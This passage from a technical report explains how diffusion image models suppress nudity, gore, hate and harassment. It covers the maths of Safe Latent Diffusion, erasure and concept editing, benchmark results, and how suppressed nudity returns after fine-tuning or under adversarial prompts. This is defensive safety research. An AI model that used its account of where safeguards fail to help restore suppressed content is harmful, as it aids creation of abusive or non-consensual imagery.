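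The filter also affected pictures of other things. Models trained on filtered data drew older women when asked for a "mother". The filtered LAION-Face model had more trouble drawing playgrounds, presumably because most of its playground pictures had contained children, and the women it drew looked more like paintings. These changes mostly didn't show up in a standard measure of image quality. A less aggressive filter solved some of the problems but caused others, such as making the CC3M model less successful at drawing playgrounds.

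### How far can a stand-in be trusted?

Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that their stand-in, pictures of children wearing glasses, has limits. Those pictures have to show a face, but CSAM may not, and their tests did not cover body poses. They also acknowledge that CSAM is more complex and that a model's ability to produce it may differ. They can't test for a difference because generating CSAM would be illegal and unethical.

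The stand-in might make a model look more dangerous than it is. Ordinary photographs often show children wearing glasses, so some pictures the filter missed probably contained the combination being tested, whereas most models have been trained on few or no examples of CSAM and would have to combine children and sex themselves. But the researchers' datasets were small, and they expect models trained on billions of images to make such combinations more easily. The figure of 12 attempts is therefore strong evidence that imperfect filtering leaves a model able to depict children, but it isn't an estimate of how many attempts CSAM would take.

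When researchers test on adult nudity, they test the other half of the combination, the model's ability to depict sex. If suppression really removed that ability, the model couldn't produce CSAM without further training. This is the best argument for using nudity as a stand-in, and the same reasoning led Stability AI to filter out adult content.

Nudity tests count visible body parts, while the legal definition concerns sexually explicit conduct and can cover a clothed child. A method might also suppress nudity better or worse in pictures of children than in pictures of adults. The published scores can't show which, because nobody can lawfully run the comparison.

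An authorised British tester might eventually be able to score a range of models on adult nudity, children with glasses and CSAM, and publish only how closely the scores agreed. If models that did well on the two lawful tests also did well on the CSAM test, other researchers could use the lawful tests with more confidence. Until someone does this, a good nudity score suggests that a model is less likely to produce CSAM, but not how much less likely.

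### Consent doesn't show in an image

Adult nudity is a worse stand-in for non-consensual intimate imagery, because the offence depends on consent, which the picture doesn't show. Suppose someone sends a naked photograph of themselves to a partner, who publishes it after they separate. The two copies are identical, but the person consented only to sharing the photograph with the partner. A classifier that uses only the image must label both copies the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them.

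Better training can't enable a classifier to tell whether a picture is consensual from how intimate it looks. If 100 pictures look equally intimate and 30 of them are nonconsensual, a classifier that blocks them all makes 70 mistakes, and one that allows them all makes 30. No classifier can do better than 30 mistakes without other information.

The table shows what a perfect nudity suppressor would do with AI-generated pictures of a real adult.

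| | The person consented | The person did not consent |
|---|---|---|
| **Nude** | blocks a lawful picture, such as a life model's portrait | blocks a harmful picture, such as a fabricated nude of a colleague |
| **Not nude** | allows an ordinary portrait | allows a harmful picture, such as a colleague in a bikini and a sexual pose |

The suppressor gets two of the four cases wrong, even though it detects nudity perfectly. Many of the Grok pictures belong in the bottom right-hand corner. The suppressor would also block nudes of invented adults, where there is no real person whose consent is needed. A company might accept losing those pictures to stop fabricated nudes of real people, but the usual scores don't show the loss because they count every blocked nude as a success.

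Information about consent has to come from outside the image. Mastercard requires adult sites to keep written consent from the people depicted, and the EU's ban allows systems that can reliably collect and demonstrate consent. An image-editing service can also detect when a user has uploaded a photograph and refuse to undress anyone in it unless that person has agreed, without having to decide from the finished image whether they are real. That safeguard depends on the company controlling the software, so it wouldn't work for an open-weight model that people run at home.

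Lawmakers can also target the tools. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* deals with generators of "purported" intimate images. It followed a promise by British ministers to ban nudification tools.

### Can a model protect a particular person?

Some recent methods, such as *VisualErase* and *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, suppress the likenesses of identifiable people, but those people are celebrities whom the model can already depict. The model cannot depict most victims of nudification until a user supplies their faces.

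Creţu and colleagues tested something close to this situation. They adapted filtered and unfiltered models to the likenesses of three child actors who became famous after the training data was collected, then generated harmless pictures of each child wearing glasses. Filtering did not significantly change raters' confidence that a picture showed the right child. The test was small, with five raters from the research team and ten pictures of each child from each model, so it could have missed a modest effect. But it provides no evidence that removing other children from the training data protects a particular child.

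The methods tested in *BODYBENCH* alter a person's photograph before publication, which could protect people the model has never seen. But potential victims have to alter their photographs themselves, and the methods can't help with unaltered pictures that other people already have.

The research itself can raise problems of consent. Creţu and colleagues took photographs of child actors from the children's public social-media profiles because they believed that publication implied consent. They later wondered whether they should have bought posed stock photographs instead, and wrote that they would ideally have asked the children and their parents. They kept the children's names and pictures out of the paper and said they would delete the adapted models when it was published.

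## What assumptions about nudity are built into the methods?

Concept suppression uses the same mathematics for nudity as for Van Gogh's style. A researcher names the unwanted concept, and the method weakens whatever the model has learned to associate with that name. This works well only if the concept has certain properties, and nudity comes closer to having them than violence, hate or harassment does. The assumption that a concept has these properties appears in three early methods, Safe Latent Diffusion, Erased Stable Diffusion and Unified Concept Editing. Many later methods are variations on these three.

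### Safe Latent Diffusion

*Safe Latent Diffusion* leaves the model's weights alone and changes guidance, the calculation that strengthens the prompt's influence. Ordinary guidance combines two noise estimates at each step:

guided estimate = ε(∅) + g [ε(p) − ε(∅)]

Here ε(∅) is the estimate without a prompt, ε(p) is the estimate with the user's prompt p, and g is the guidance factor, commonly 7.5. The method adds a third estimate, ε(s), for a text s that lists unwanted content, from "hate" and "nudity" to "vandalism". It then subtracts a correction, γ:

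guided estimate = ε(∅) + g [ε(p) − ε(∅) − γ]

γ = μ [ε(s) − ε(∅)]

The difference ε(s) − ε(∅) is the direction in which the unwanted words would push the picture, and μ sets how much of it to subtract. Each estimate is a long list of numbers, and each number belongs to a small area of the compressed image. The method chooses μ separately for each one. If ε(p) − ε(s) is at or above a threshold λ, μ is 0 and that number stays as it was. Otherwise μ is the size of the difference multiplied by a safety scale S, up to a maximum of 1. (The published formula takes the larger of 1 and that product, but the accompanying text describes a cap, so the formula probably contains a misprint.)

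Suppose one of these numbers is 0.10 without a prompt, 0.12 with the user's prompt and 0.15 with the list of unwanted terms. Ordinary guidance gives 0.10 + 7.5 × 0.02 = 0.25. On the method's medium setting, the threshold λ is 0.01 and S is 1,000. Since 0.12 − 0.15 is below the threshold, μ is 1 and γ is 0.05. The result is 0.10 + 7.5 × (0.02 − 0.05) = −0.125, which moves the number away from the unwanted content instead of towards it. If the unwanted terms had given 0.05, the difference would have been 0.07, above the threshold, and the number would have stayed at 0.25.

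On most settings, the method waits several steps before it intervenes so that the image's overall composition can form first. It also keeps a running average of its corrections, ν, to speed up changes that continue in the same direction. After each step, the average becomes βν + (1 − β)γ, where γ is the latest correction and β controls how slowly the average changes. The next correction includes a fraction of this average.

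The paper offers four settings, because a professional artist and a four-year-old child need different things from an image generator.

| Setting | Steps before it starts | S | λ | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | removes superficial blood, but may leave nudity in oil paintings |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | may put a naked person in a bikini |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | adds more clothing, such as a dress |
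| Maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1 | adds still more clothing and often changes the whole picture |

### Erased Stable Diffusion

Erased Stable Diffusion builds a similar correction into the weights by retraining the model. Gandikota and colleagues start from the images they want the new model to produce:

P′(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c | x)^η

P(x) is the probability that the original model produces the image x, and P′(x) is the probability that the new model does. P(c | x) is the probability that x shows the unwanted concept c, η is the strength of the suppression, and ∝ means "is proportional to". An image that clearly shows the concept has a high P(c | x), so dividing by it makes the new model less likely to produce that image.

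Nobody can calculate these probabilities for every possible image. But a diffusion model's noise estimate shows which small changes would make an image more likely, and that is enough. Bayes' theorem replaces P(c | x) with P(x | c)P(c) / P(x). Taking the logarithm and then the gradient turns the formula into a rule about noise estimates:

ε′(c) = ε(∅) − η [ε(c) − ε(∅)]

ε(c) is the original model's estimate for a prompt that names the concept, and ε′(c) is the estimate that the new model should learn to give for the same prompt. If ε(∅) is 0.10, ε(c) is 0.15 and η is 1, the new model should learn to give 0.05. The prompt now pushes as far away from the concept as it used to push towards it.

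Training needs no outside images. A copy of the model partly generates an image of the concept, and the frozen original makes its two estimates for that image. The software uses the formula to combine these estimates, then adjusts the copy to match the result. Gandikota and colleagues repeat this 1,000 times.

"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" retrains different weights depending on what is being removed. For an artist's style, it retrains only the cross-attention layers, where the words of the prompt enter, so that the change mainly affects prompts that name the artist. For nudity, it retrains everything except those layers, because the aim is to remove nudity even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

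Suppressing nudity more strongly also does more damage to images of ordinary objects. Raising the suppression strength, η, from 1 to 10 let the method remove 92% of nudity cases instead of 83%, but the share of ordinary objects that a classifier could recognise fell by 34% instead of 7%.

### Unified Concept Editing

Unified Concept Editing changes only the cross-attention layers, and it calculates the new weights instead of training them. The text encoder turns each word into a vector (a list of numbers). In each cross-attention layer, one matrix (a grid of numbers) turns that vector into a "key", which helps determine where in the image the word applies. Another matrix turns the same vector into a "value", which carries what the word adds there.

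Gandikota and colleagues edit both matrices in the same way. For each original matrix W₀, they look for a new matrix W that makes this total as small as possible:

Σ ‖W tᵢ − W₀ aᵢ‖² + Σ ‖W pⱼ − W₀ pⱼ‖²

The vectors tᵢ represent the target concepts, aᵢ their anchors, and pⱼ the concepts to preserve. Σ means a sum over all the vectors indexed by i or j, and ‖ ‖² is the squared length of a vector. The first sum is small if the new matrix gives nearly the same result for each target as the old matrix gave for its anchor. The second is small if the results for the preserved concepts barely change.

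Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer in one step. Novello and Tonello write it compactly, with a weight λ₁ for the preserved concepts and a weight λ₂ for keeping the whole matrix close to the original:

W = W₀ (Σ aᵢtᵢᵀ + λ₁ Σ pⱼpⱼᵀ + λ₂ I)(Σ tᵢtᵢᵀ + λ₁ Σ pⱼpⱼᵀ + λ₂ I)⁻¹

I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The small T turns a column of numbers into a row, and ⁻¹ means the inverse of a matrix. Without the λ₂ term, the second bracket might have no inverse. The original paper prevents this by also preserving every axis of the vector space.

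In an edit that takes less than a minute, Gandikota and colleagues replace an artist's name with "art" and "nudity" with an empty prompt. They could remove 100 artists with little loss of image quality, but by 500 the FID score (lower is better) had risen from 14.5 to 72.4.

The calculation works on any model with this kind of cross-attention, according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), but Novello and Tonello found that it is less effective on larger models. Stable Diffusion XL has 340 million weights in the relevant matrices, compared with 19 million in version 1.5. After an edit to remove Van Gogh's style from the larger model, an automatic classifier still recognised it in 86% of pictures.

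### A worked example

Suppose a model knows only three words, whose vectors are at right angles to each other: "naked" is (1, 0, 0), "clothed" is (0, 1, 0) and "blood" is (0, 0, 1). Let W₀ be the identity matrix, so that each word initially produces its own vector. The target is "naked", and "clothed" is both its anchor and a concept to preserve. Nobody has listed "blood". With λ₁ and λ₂ both set to 1, the first bracket of the formula is

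| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

and the second has 2, 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the first by the inverse of the second divides its columns by 2, 2 and 1. The columns of the result show what each word now produces.

| Word | Before | After the edit | After an exact edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| naked | (1, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
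| clothed | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| blood | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

"Clothed" stays where it was, as does "blood", because the vector for "blood" has nothing in common with the other two. "Naked" moves only halfway to "clothed" because the λ₂ term limits the change. The part of "naked" that remains shrinks as word vectors get longer. If all three vectors had a length of 10 instead of 1, only about 1% of "naked" would be left.

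Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model*, get rid of the remainder altogether. Their method, ErasePro, requires W tᵢ to equal W₀ aᵢ exactly and then looks for the smallest change to the matrix that achieves this:

W = W₀ + W₀ (A − T)(TᵀT)⁻¹Tᵀ

T and A are matrices whose columns are the target and anchor vectors. This produces the last column of the table. ErasePro also spreads the change over many layers, starting in the text encoder. Chen and colleagues mapped "naked" to "clothed" and then used prompts that mentioned nakedness. An automatic check found the target in 99% of pictures after Unified Concept Editing and in none after ErasePro.

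Real word vectors overlap, so an edit that moves "naked" to "clothed" also moves other words to the extent that they share its direction. This is useful if "topless" shares most of that direction, but the edit also slightly changes the "bare" in "bare trees" if it shares some. A word's vector also depends on the rest of the prompt, so an edit based on "naked figure" may fit a longer prompt less well. Chen and colleagues give this as a reason why nudity reappears with complex prompts.

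### Four assumptions and four harms

All three methods work best when the harm can be named in a word or two, is visible in one region of the image, counts as a violation every time it appears, and has a safe substitute that the model can put in its place. The table applies these conditions to four examples, based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Harm | Can a word or two name it? | Is it visible in one region? | Is every appearance a violation? | Is there a safe replacement? |
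|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | mostly | usually | no, though a strict policy can treat it that way | usually clothing |
| Bloodshed | partly | often | no | sometimes |
| A hate symbol in a history lesson | yes | yes | no | no |
| Harassment of a named person | no | rarely | no | no |

Each method starts from text that names the harm, and its effect can extend beyond the exact wording. Gandikota and colleagues used Erased Stable Diffusion to erase five indirect descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Famous Tower in Paris", and then asked for the tower by name. It appeared in 79 of 100 pictures from the original model and in an average of 38 from the retrained ones. Erasing the descriptions therefore affected the tower's name as well, but the tower still appeared nearly half as often as before.

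Nudity suits this approach because a few close synonyms cover most of it. A swastika is also easy to specify because it has an exact name. The word "blood" covers only part of violence, since a strangling may involve none. A request for a harassing image doesn't need the word "harassment", since someone who wants to humiliate a colleague called Anna can ask for a picture of Anna with a pig's head.

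The worked example shows why it is difficult to suppress a harmful combination of harmless words. Unified Concept Editing applies the same matrix to each word's vector separately. If "Anna" and "pig" are both on the list of concepts to preserve, each produces almost the same output as before, and so does the insulting combination. The text encoder mixes some context into each vector, so the words aren't completely separate, but the formula has no term for combinations. Xie and colleagues list suppressing combinations among the practical problems that the field has underexplored.

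Some newer methods use pictures as well as words. Pictures may help with targets that are hard to describe, but someone still has to decide what they should show. *Erased but Recoverable* introduces a method that trains on 200 images of its target, which the researchers generated with variations on the prompt "a photo of nudity". Xie and colleagues report that Few-shot Unlearning, which uses four real images of each target, still struggles with ideas such as "freedom" and even with "church".

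Of these methods, *Safe Latent Diffusion* relies most on the assumption that nudity occupies one region of the image, because it decides separately for each small area whether to intervene. It also delays its intervention, which preserves the composition and changes mainly details. This is sensible when the harm is a detail, such as bare skin in an otherwise acceptable picture, but less helpful when the harm is in the composition, as in a picture of a crowd surrounding a frightened man.

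Erased Stable Diffusion changes the noise estimate for the whole image, so it depends less on location. But it sometimes removed only the most distinctive part of a target. Churches lost their crosses and parachutes lost their ribs, while the buildings and canopies remained. Erasing bloodshed could similarly leave a picture of a stabbing without blood. A body-part detector would have nothing to flag, and a test that used a blood detector would score the erasure as successful.

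All three methods treat every appearance of a concept as a violation, because they have no information about why a user wants a picture. If a developer replaces "swastika" with an empty prompt, the symbol disappears from a neo-Nazi poster and also from a textbook illustration of a rally in 1936. German law exempts teaching from its ban on such symbols, but the edited matrix can't make that exception. Similarly, a filter for blood also removes pictures of surgery, blood donation and war reporting.

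Suppressing nudity also suppresses legitimate images, such as museum nudes and medical drawings, but the loss would be much greater for violence, because news, history and fiction are full of it. *Safe Latent Diffusion* acknowledges that what counts as inappropriate depends on the person and the context, and it responds by offering four strength settings. A school could choose a stronger setting than an art studio, but neither could use the settings to allow a nude in an anatomy lesson and refuse the same nude elsewhere.

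Unified Concept Editing needs an explicit anchor, a safe concept to replace the one being removed. "Clothed" is a good anchor for "naked" because the rest of the scene can usually stay the same. Chen and colleagues use "clothed" only for prompts that mention nakedness, and an empty prompt for those that merely imply it, such as one about a man in the shower. Safe Latent Diffusion and Erased Stable Diffusion don't need an explicit anchor, but they measure their corrections from the model's estimate without a prompt, which assumes that its default output is harmless. This isn't always true, since image models sometimes produce sexualised pictures when nobody has asked for them.

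Mathematically, any concept can serve as the anchor that replaces the erased one. Chen and colleagues even successfully replaced "man" with "dog". It is harder to decide what the picture should show instead. A blank armband on a Nazi officer misrepresents history, and removing the blood from a war photograph may make the war look harmless. To prevent harassing images of Anna, the only obvious replacement is a different person, but then the model can no longer draw her at all, even for her own birthday card.

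The same assumptions hold for Van Gogh's style and the tench, which also have short names and obvious substitutes, and hardly anyone minds if a test model loses them completely. So the assumptions don't show that researchers designed the methods around naked bodies. More likely, nudity was the harmful target that best suited methods that also had to work on styles and objects.

### Does the suppression last?

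In 2023 Gandikota and colleagues wrote that Erased Stable Diffusion removes a concept "permanently", so that even a user with access to the weights can't get around the removal. They contrasted it with output filters and guidance, which users of an open-weight model can switch off. But those users can also train the model further, and many do for innocent reasons, such as teaching it to draw their own pet.

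*Erased but Recoverable* tested how this affects suppression. The researchers took models that had been through one of seven suppression methods and taught each to draw a particular dog, using four photographs and 200 training steps. They ran the experiment with each of three common training techniques, DreamBooth, LoRA and Custom Diffusion. The table shows how often test prompts then produced nudity. SPM, or semi-permeable membranes, is the method that Civitai adopted, and SHACE is the paper's own method.

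| Method | Before further training | After DreamBooth | After LoRA | After Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 44% | 50% | 57% | 34% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 28% | 54% | 53% | 58% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 52% | 83% | 70% | 81% |
| SPM | 44% | 58% | 52% | 60% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% | 30% | 25% | 17% |
| ResAlign | 12% | 14% | 14% | 12% |
| SHACE | 2% | 6% | 4% | 2% |

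The failure rate for Unified Concept Editing roughly doubled in this experiment, even though nobody was trying to bring nudity back. Co-Erasing initially matched SHACE but then lost much of its advantage. With prompts written to defeat the suppression, Co-Erasing's failure rate rose from 12% to 77% after DreamBooth. A developer who tested only the released model would have had no warning of these increases.

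The size of the effect depends on the target. Unified Concept Editing's suppression of nudity was much less durable than its suppression of guns, which went from 8% to 10% after DreamBooth fine-tuning, or of Van Gogh's style, which stayed at 2%. With Erased Stable Diffusion, however, guns rose from 2% to 24%.

The nudity figures probably overstate how much explicit content came back, because they use the broadest version of the NudeNet count, which includes bare feet and armpits. But every column uses the same count, so its breadth doesn't obviously explain why most methods got worse and ResAlign barely changed.

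The researchers trace the problem to attention heads, small units inside the attention layers that each process part of the information. Some heads change little during further training, and afterward they are also the closest to their state in the original model, before any suppression. SHACE therefore leaves the 30 most stable cross-attention heads unchanged and applies the suppression to the remaining weights.

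The comparisons support only part of this explanation. Without protected heads, failures on guns rose from 0% to 34% after DreamBooth, compared with a rise from 0% to 6% with SHACE. But protecting 30 random heads, or the 30 least stable ones, also kept failures to 4%. Much of the benefit on ordinary prompts may therefore come from protecting some heads, regardless of which ones. The choice of heads mattered more with hostile prompts, where the failure rate was 16% with the stable heads, 42% with random ones and 38% with the least stable.

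*Erased but Recoverable* also acknowledges that no method of this kind, including SHACE, can guarantee protection against someone who deliberately retrains a model on the suppressed content. Changing an open-weight model's weights makes misuse harder and accidental recovery less likely, but it can't make the content permanently unavailable.

### Methods that judge context, identity or a written policy

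A safeguard against harassment would need to consider who is in the picture and what is happening to them, and one against hate symbols would need to consider the setting. Few suppression methods consider any of these things or follow a written policy, which would let an operator change the rules without retraining the model.

SafeText is a partial exception because it can take some context into account. As Xie and colleagues describe it, it retrains the text encoder on whole prompts, moving the vectors of unsafe prompts away from their original positions and keeping those of safe prompts close to theirs. In principle, someone could label a prompt for a history lesson as safe and a prompt for a propaganda poster as unsafe, even if both mention a swastika. But a user can describe a propaganda poster as a history lesson, and the method has no information beyond the prompt to check that description.

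Several methods suppress celebrities' likenesses regardless of harm, so they block flattering portraits as well as humiliating ones. Rules based on both identity and harm exist mainly in the software around hosted models. Civitai blocked prompts that paired certain celebrities' names with sexual terms, and X blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Neither rule requires changing the model's weights.

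The list of terms in *Safe Latent Diffusion* is the closest that any of the three early methods comes to a written policy. An operator can edit the list at any time, for example to add "swastika", but has no way to add an exception such as "except in teaching materials". AI models that answer questions about images are more flexible. The stricter nudity test for *VisualErase* used one of them, LlavaGuard, to apply a detailed definition of nudity. But in that test LlavaGuard only scored finished pictures and did not change what the generator could produce. Example-based guidance uses pictures of the unwanted content instead of a name for it, but still has no rule about purpose or consent.

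The choice of tests may help explain the shortage. A method that allowed museum nudes and blocked fabricated nudes of real people would do worse on a standard nudity count than one that blocked both. Another reason is technical. The developer of an open-weight model can build a rule into the weights to draw clothes instead of naked bodies, but a rule about consent or the user's purpose depends on software around the model, which users can remove.

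## How well do the methods work on violence, hate and harassment?

Concept suppression can work about as well on gore and visible violence as on nudity, but it works much less well on harassment, self-harm and illegal activity. The best evidence comes from *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, a November 2026 study at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) that tested older methods and a new one on all seven I2P categories. The researchers designed the new method, so they had a reason to favour it over the older ones, but no obvious reason to favour one kind of harm over another.

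### The same test for seven harms

For each category, the KAIST researchers used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate a picture from each of the 60 prompts that ranked highest on Q16's measure of inappropriate content. Qwen3-VL-8B, an AI model that answers questions about images, then labeled each picture as one of four things: safe, partial violation, full violation or not relevant. "Not relevant" means that the picture contains nothing the category could apply to, such as a picture without people in the nudity test.

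The main measure, the safety rate, is the share of pictures that the judge rated as safe or as a partial violation. This is generous, since a picture of someone topless but wearing trousers can count as a partial violation on the nudity test.

The table gives the safety rates in percent. SAFREE, a method from 2025, moves the prompt's vectors away from harmful meanings without changing the model's weights.

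| Category | Unmodified model | UCE | SAFREE | KAIST's method | SAFREE's gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 68.3 | 60.0 | 83.3 | 98.3 | +15 |
| Violence | 36.7 | 36.7 | 73.3 | 88.3 | +37 |
| Shocking | 15.0 | 20.0 | 81.7 | 93.3 | +67 |
| Hate | 25.0 | 25.0 | 43.3 | 66.7 | +18 |
| Harassment | 25.0 | 23.3 | 28.3 | 63.3 | +3 |
| Illegal activity | 31.7 | 28.3 | 35.0 | 46.7 | +3 |
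| Self-harm | 43.3 | 43.3 | 36.7 | 58.3 | −7 |

SAFREE improved far more on violence and shocking images than on sexual content, so it does not work only on nudity. It ends at 83% on sexual content and 28% on harassment, but most of that gap existed in the unmodified model, which was already at 68% and 25%.

Sexual content also had less room for improvement, so the share of the original failures that each method fixed is a fairer measure. SAFREE fixed 78% of failures on shocking images, 58% on violence and 47% on sexual content, but only 24% on hate and about 5% on harassment and illegal activity. TRCE, a 2025 method that retrains the model, and KAIST's own method scored higher but showed the same pattern. Both fixed at least half of the failures on sexual content, violence and shocking images, and did worse on the other four categories.

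This suggests that the main divide is between harms visible in the picture, such as gore and nudity, and harms that depend on context, which are harder to handle. Not every method fits this pattern. CASteer, another recent method, fixed 84% of the failures on violence but only 10% on shocking images, and UCE hardly helped with anything.

Small differences in the table could be due to chance. SAFREE's gain on harassment amounts to two pictures out of 60, and its loss on self-harm to four. The researchers repeated some of their nudity tests three times, but not these.

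The choice of prompts also affects the unmodified model's safety rate. Q16 is poor at recognising nudity, so the sexual prompts it ranks highest may be fairly mild. On P4D's adversarial nudity prompts, the unmodified model's safety rate was 25%, the same as for harassment in the table.

The harassment test is also limited because the judge looks for pictures that show harassment, such as a frightened person cornered by a group. A humiliating picture of a real colleague could pass if it showed no bullying, even though someone might use it to bully that colleague. KAIST's method suppresses several sub-concepts under harassment, including "political mockery", which would cover a good deal of lawful satire.

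A company would usually want to suppress all these harms at once, but some methods work less well that way. When the researchers set SAFREE to suppress all seven categories together, its average safety rate fell from 54.5% to 41.9%. On shocking images, the rate fell from 82% to 25%. The average for KAIST's method barely changed, from 73.6% to 73.1%.

### Does the judge agree with people?

The KAIST researchers asked 20 volunteers to label 400 pictures. For the 328 that received at least three votes, they compared the majority's label with the judge's. Counting safe and partial as one label, the two matched on 93% of the pictures for sexual content, 90% for violence, 79% for hate and 70% for harassment. With all four labels separate, they matched on 84% for sexual content and 45% for harassment. Each category had only about 40 pictures, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between sexual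 content and harassment is probably too large to be chance.

The judge was usually too strict. It labeled 85 pictures full violations, but people agreed about only 32 of them. It missed two of the 34 pictures that people considered full violations. The safety rates in the table are therefore probably too low overall, and some of the apparent harassment failures may be pictures that people would accept.

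This makes progress on harassment hard to measure. If the judge and the public disagree about three pictures in ten, a gain of a few points could easily come from the judge's mistakes. A developer who tuned a method to raise the score might also put much of the effort into pictures nobody minds.

But the judge's errors don't explain the whole divide. Some harms seem hard to suppress even when they are fairly easy to recognise. The judge agreed with people about illegal activity 88% of the time, yet SAFREE gained only three points there. On shocking images, where agreement was only 76%, SAFREE gained 67 points.

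People also agree about violence. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), agreement among human raters was about 0.85 for both sexually explicit and violent images, and 0.80 for self-harm. The paper describes all three scores as almost perfect. This weakens the argument that violence is too vague to test.

Hate can be less clear-cut. For *AnimalFarm* (2026), a study of hateful images featuring animals and other characters with human traits, two people gave the same label to 96% of the images. But the labels were so lopsided that chance alone would have produced about 91% agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.56. Hateful images with something obvious to see were again easier to judge. The raters seldom disagreed about explicit props such as a noose, and most of their disagreements concerned ambiguous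 details, such as a choice of colour or an animal's clothing.

### When a ruined picture counts as safe

A method that suppresses a concept too strongly can ruin the picture, leaving blur or noise, a problem called collapse. NudeNet finds no body parts in noise, so a test based on it counts the ruined picture as a success, and a nearly useless model can appear perfectly safe.

The "not relevant" label is meant to catch pictures that avoid a violation only because their subject is missing. RECE, a later relative of UCE, produced no full violations on the Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts, but the judge called 46% of its pictures not relevant because they no longer contained a person. The table shows how much this matters for other harms.

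| Method and category | Safe or partial | Full violation | Not relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion (maximum), self-harm | 5.0% | 8.3% | 86.7% |
| RECE, illegal activity | 13.3% | 1.7% | 85.0% |
| SAFREE, harassment | 28.3% | 70.0% | 1.7% |
| KAIST's method, harassment | 63.3% | 15.0% | 21.7% |
| KAIST's method, illegal activity | 46.7% | 15.0% | 38.3% |

RECE suppresses illegal activity very well if we count only full violations, but it scores very poorly on the safety rate because that measure counts every irrelevant picture as a failure. Its actual performance is probably somewhere in between. A picture with no people and no sign of a crime is harmless, and it may even be what the user wanted, since many I2P prompts look innocent.

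"Not relevant" is also a broader label than "ruined". In an additional nudity test, the KAIST researchers checked every picture from their own method that had received this label. All were clear and recognisable but departed from the requested scene. The researchers did not report a similar check for the older methods, so these figures don't show how many pictures were ruined.

KAIST's method looks better when measured by full violations than by the safety rate. It cut full violations from 73% to 15% on harassment and from 65% to 15% on illegal activity. It did less well on self-harm, where full violations fell only from 55% to 28%. The judge rated just 10% of the method's self-harm pictures completely safe, slightly fewer than the 12% from the unmodified model. Most of the other pictures counted in its safety rate were partial violations.

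### Splitting a broad harm into parts

KAIST's method divides each harm into about four parts. For violence, these are blood and gore, threats with weapons, physical fights and severe distress. Each part has short unsafe phrases, safe replacements and a few example pictures. For instance, the method pairs "knife attack" with "handshake" and "blood splatter" with "clean scene".

The method first decides whether to intervene. At each denoising step it compares the direction in which the user's prompt is pushing the picture with the direction in which the harmful phrases would push it. If the two are similar enough, the method switches on and stays on. It then uses the cross-attention layers to find where in the picture each part of the harm is appearing, and assigns each small area to the part that fits best. Finally, it corrects the noise estimate:

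new estimate = guided estimate + s Σ M_f [ε(a_f) − ε(h_f)]

h_f stands for the unsafe phrases for part f, and a_f for their safe replacements. M_f is a map of where that part appears, and s is the strength of the correction. The correction moves an area that is starting to show a knife attack towards a handshake, and an area with blood towards a clean scene.

To see whether dividing each harm into parts helps, the researchers averaged the parts into a single direction and ran the test again. The average safety rate fell from 73.6% to 67.6%. The rate for sexual content stayed at 98.3%, but it fell by 12 points for self-harm, 10 for illegal activity and 8 for hate. This fits the idea that a single direction is enough for nudity but not for harms that take many forms.

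However, dividing a harm into parts seems to help mostly by keeping pictures relevant to the request, and to remove little additional harm. Averaging the parts raised the share of irrelevant pictures from 14.3% to 19.8%, but raised full violations only from 12.1% to 12.6%. On violence, averaging lowered full violations from 5.0% to 1.7%.

Removing the example pictures lowered the safety rate from 67% to 55% on hate and from 58% to 35% on self-harm. The paper credits the pictures with the large improvement over SAFREE on harassment, but its own experiment doesn't support that, since the safety rate on harassment was 65% without them and 63% with them.

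*Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, from March 2026, identifies the parts of a harmful concept automatically instead of relying on a person to list them. The researchers wrote 400 prompts for each concept and made a copy of each prompt with the concept removed. They generated four pictures from every prompt and used CLIP to turn each picture into a vector. They then subtracted the harmless vectors from the harmful ones and used an algorithm to sort the large set of differences into 16 clusters.

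The centre of each cluster is a "prototype" of the concept. For violence, different prototypes might represent bloodshed, gunfights and riots. The image model takes text as input, so the researchers then trained a string of artificial words to match each prototype. When a user enters a prompt, the method finds the closest prototype and, if the match is close enough, steers away from it.

The researchers tested from 1 to 128 prototypes for sexual content and for shocking images. Detections fell as the number rose to 16, but the pictures also matched their prompts less well. Larger sets restored much of the match to the prompts and suppressed the concepts about as well, so 16 is a reasonable choice but not clearly the best. The researchers used only one prototype for an artist's style and two for a cartoon character. Sexual content, like shocking images, needed many more, which is further evidence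 that it is a broader concept than visible nudity.

On the full set of I2P prompts, Q16 flagged 35.6% of the unmodified model's pictures and 5.2% of those made with prototypes. With prototypes, the rate fell from 40% to 6% for violence, from 21% to 4% for hate and from 20% to 6% for harassment. TRCE did almost as well overall, at 5.7%.

### Would another judge pick the same winner?

Suppressing harassment looks much easier in those Q16 scores than in the KAIST study. In the prototype study, even SAFREE halved the harassment rate, from 20% to 10%. The two studies used different prompts, but the choice of judge also matters. When the KAIST study scored its own harassment pictures with Q16, the share flagged fell from 53% for the unmodified model to 32% with SAFREE. Qwen3-VL-8B found full violations in 73% and 70% of the same pictures, so by its measure SAFREE hardly helped.

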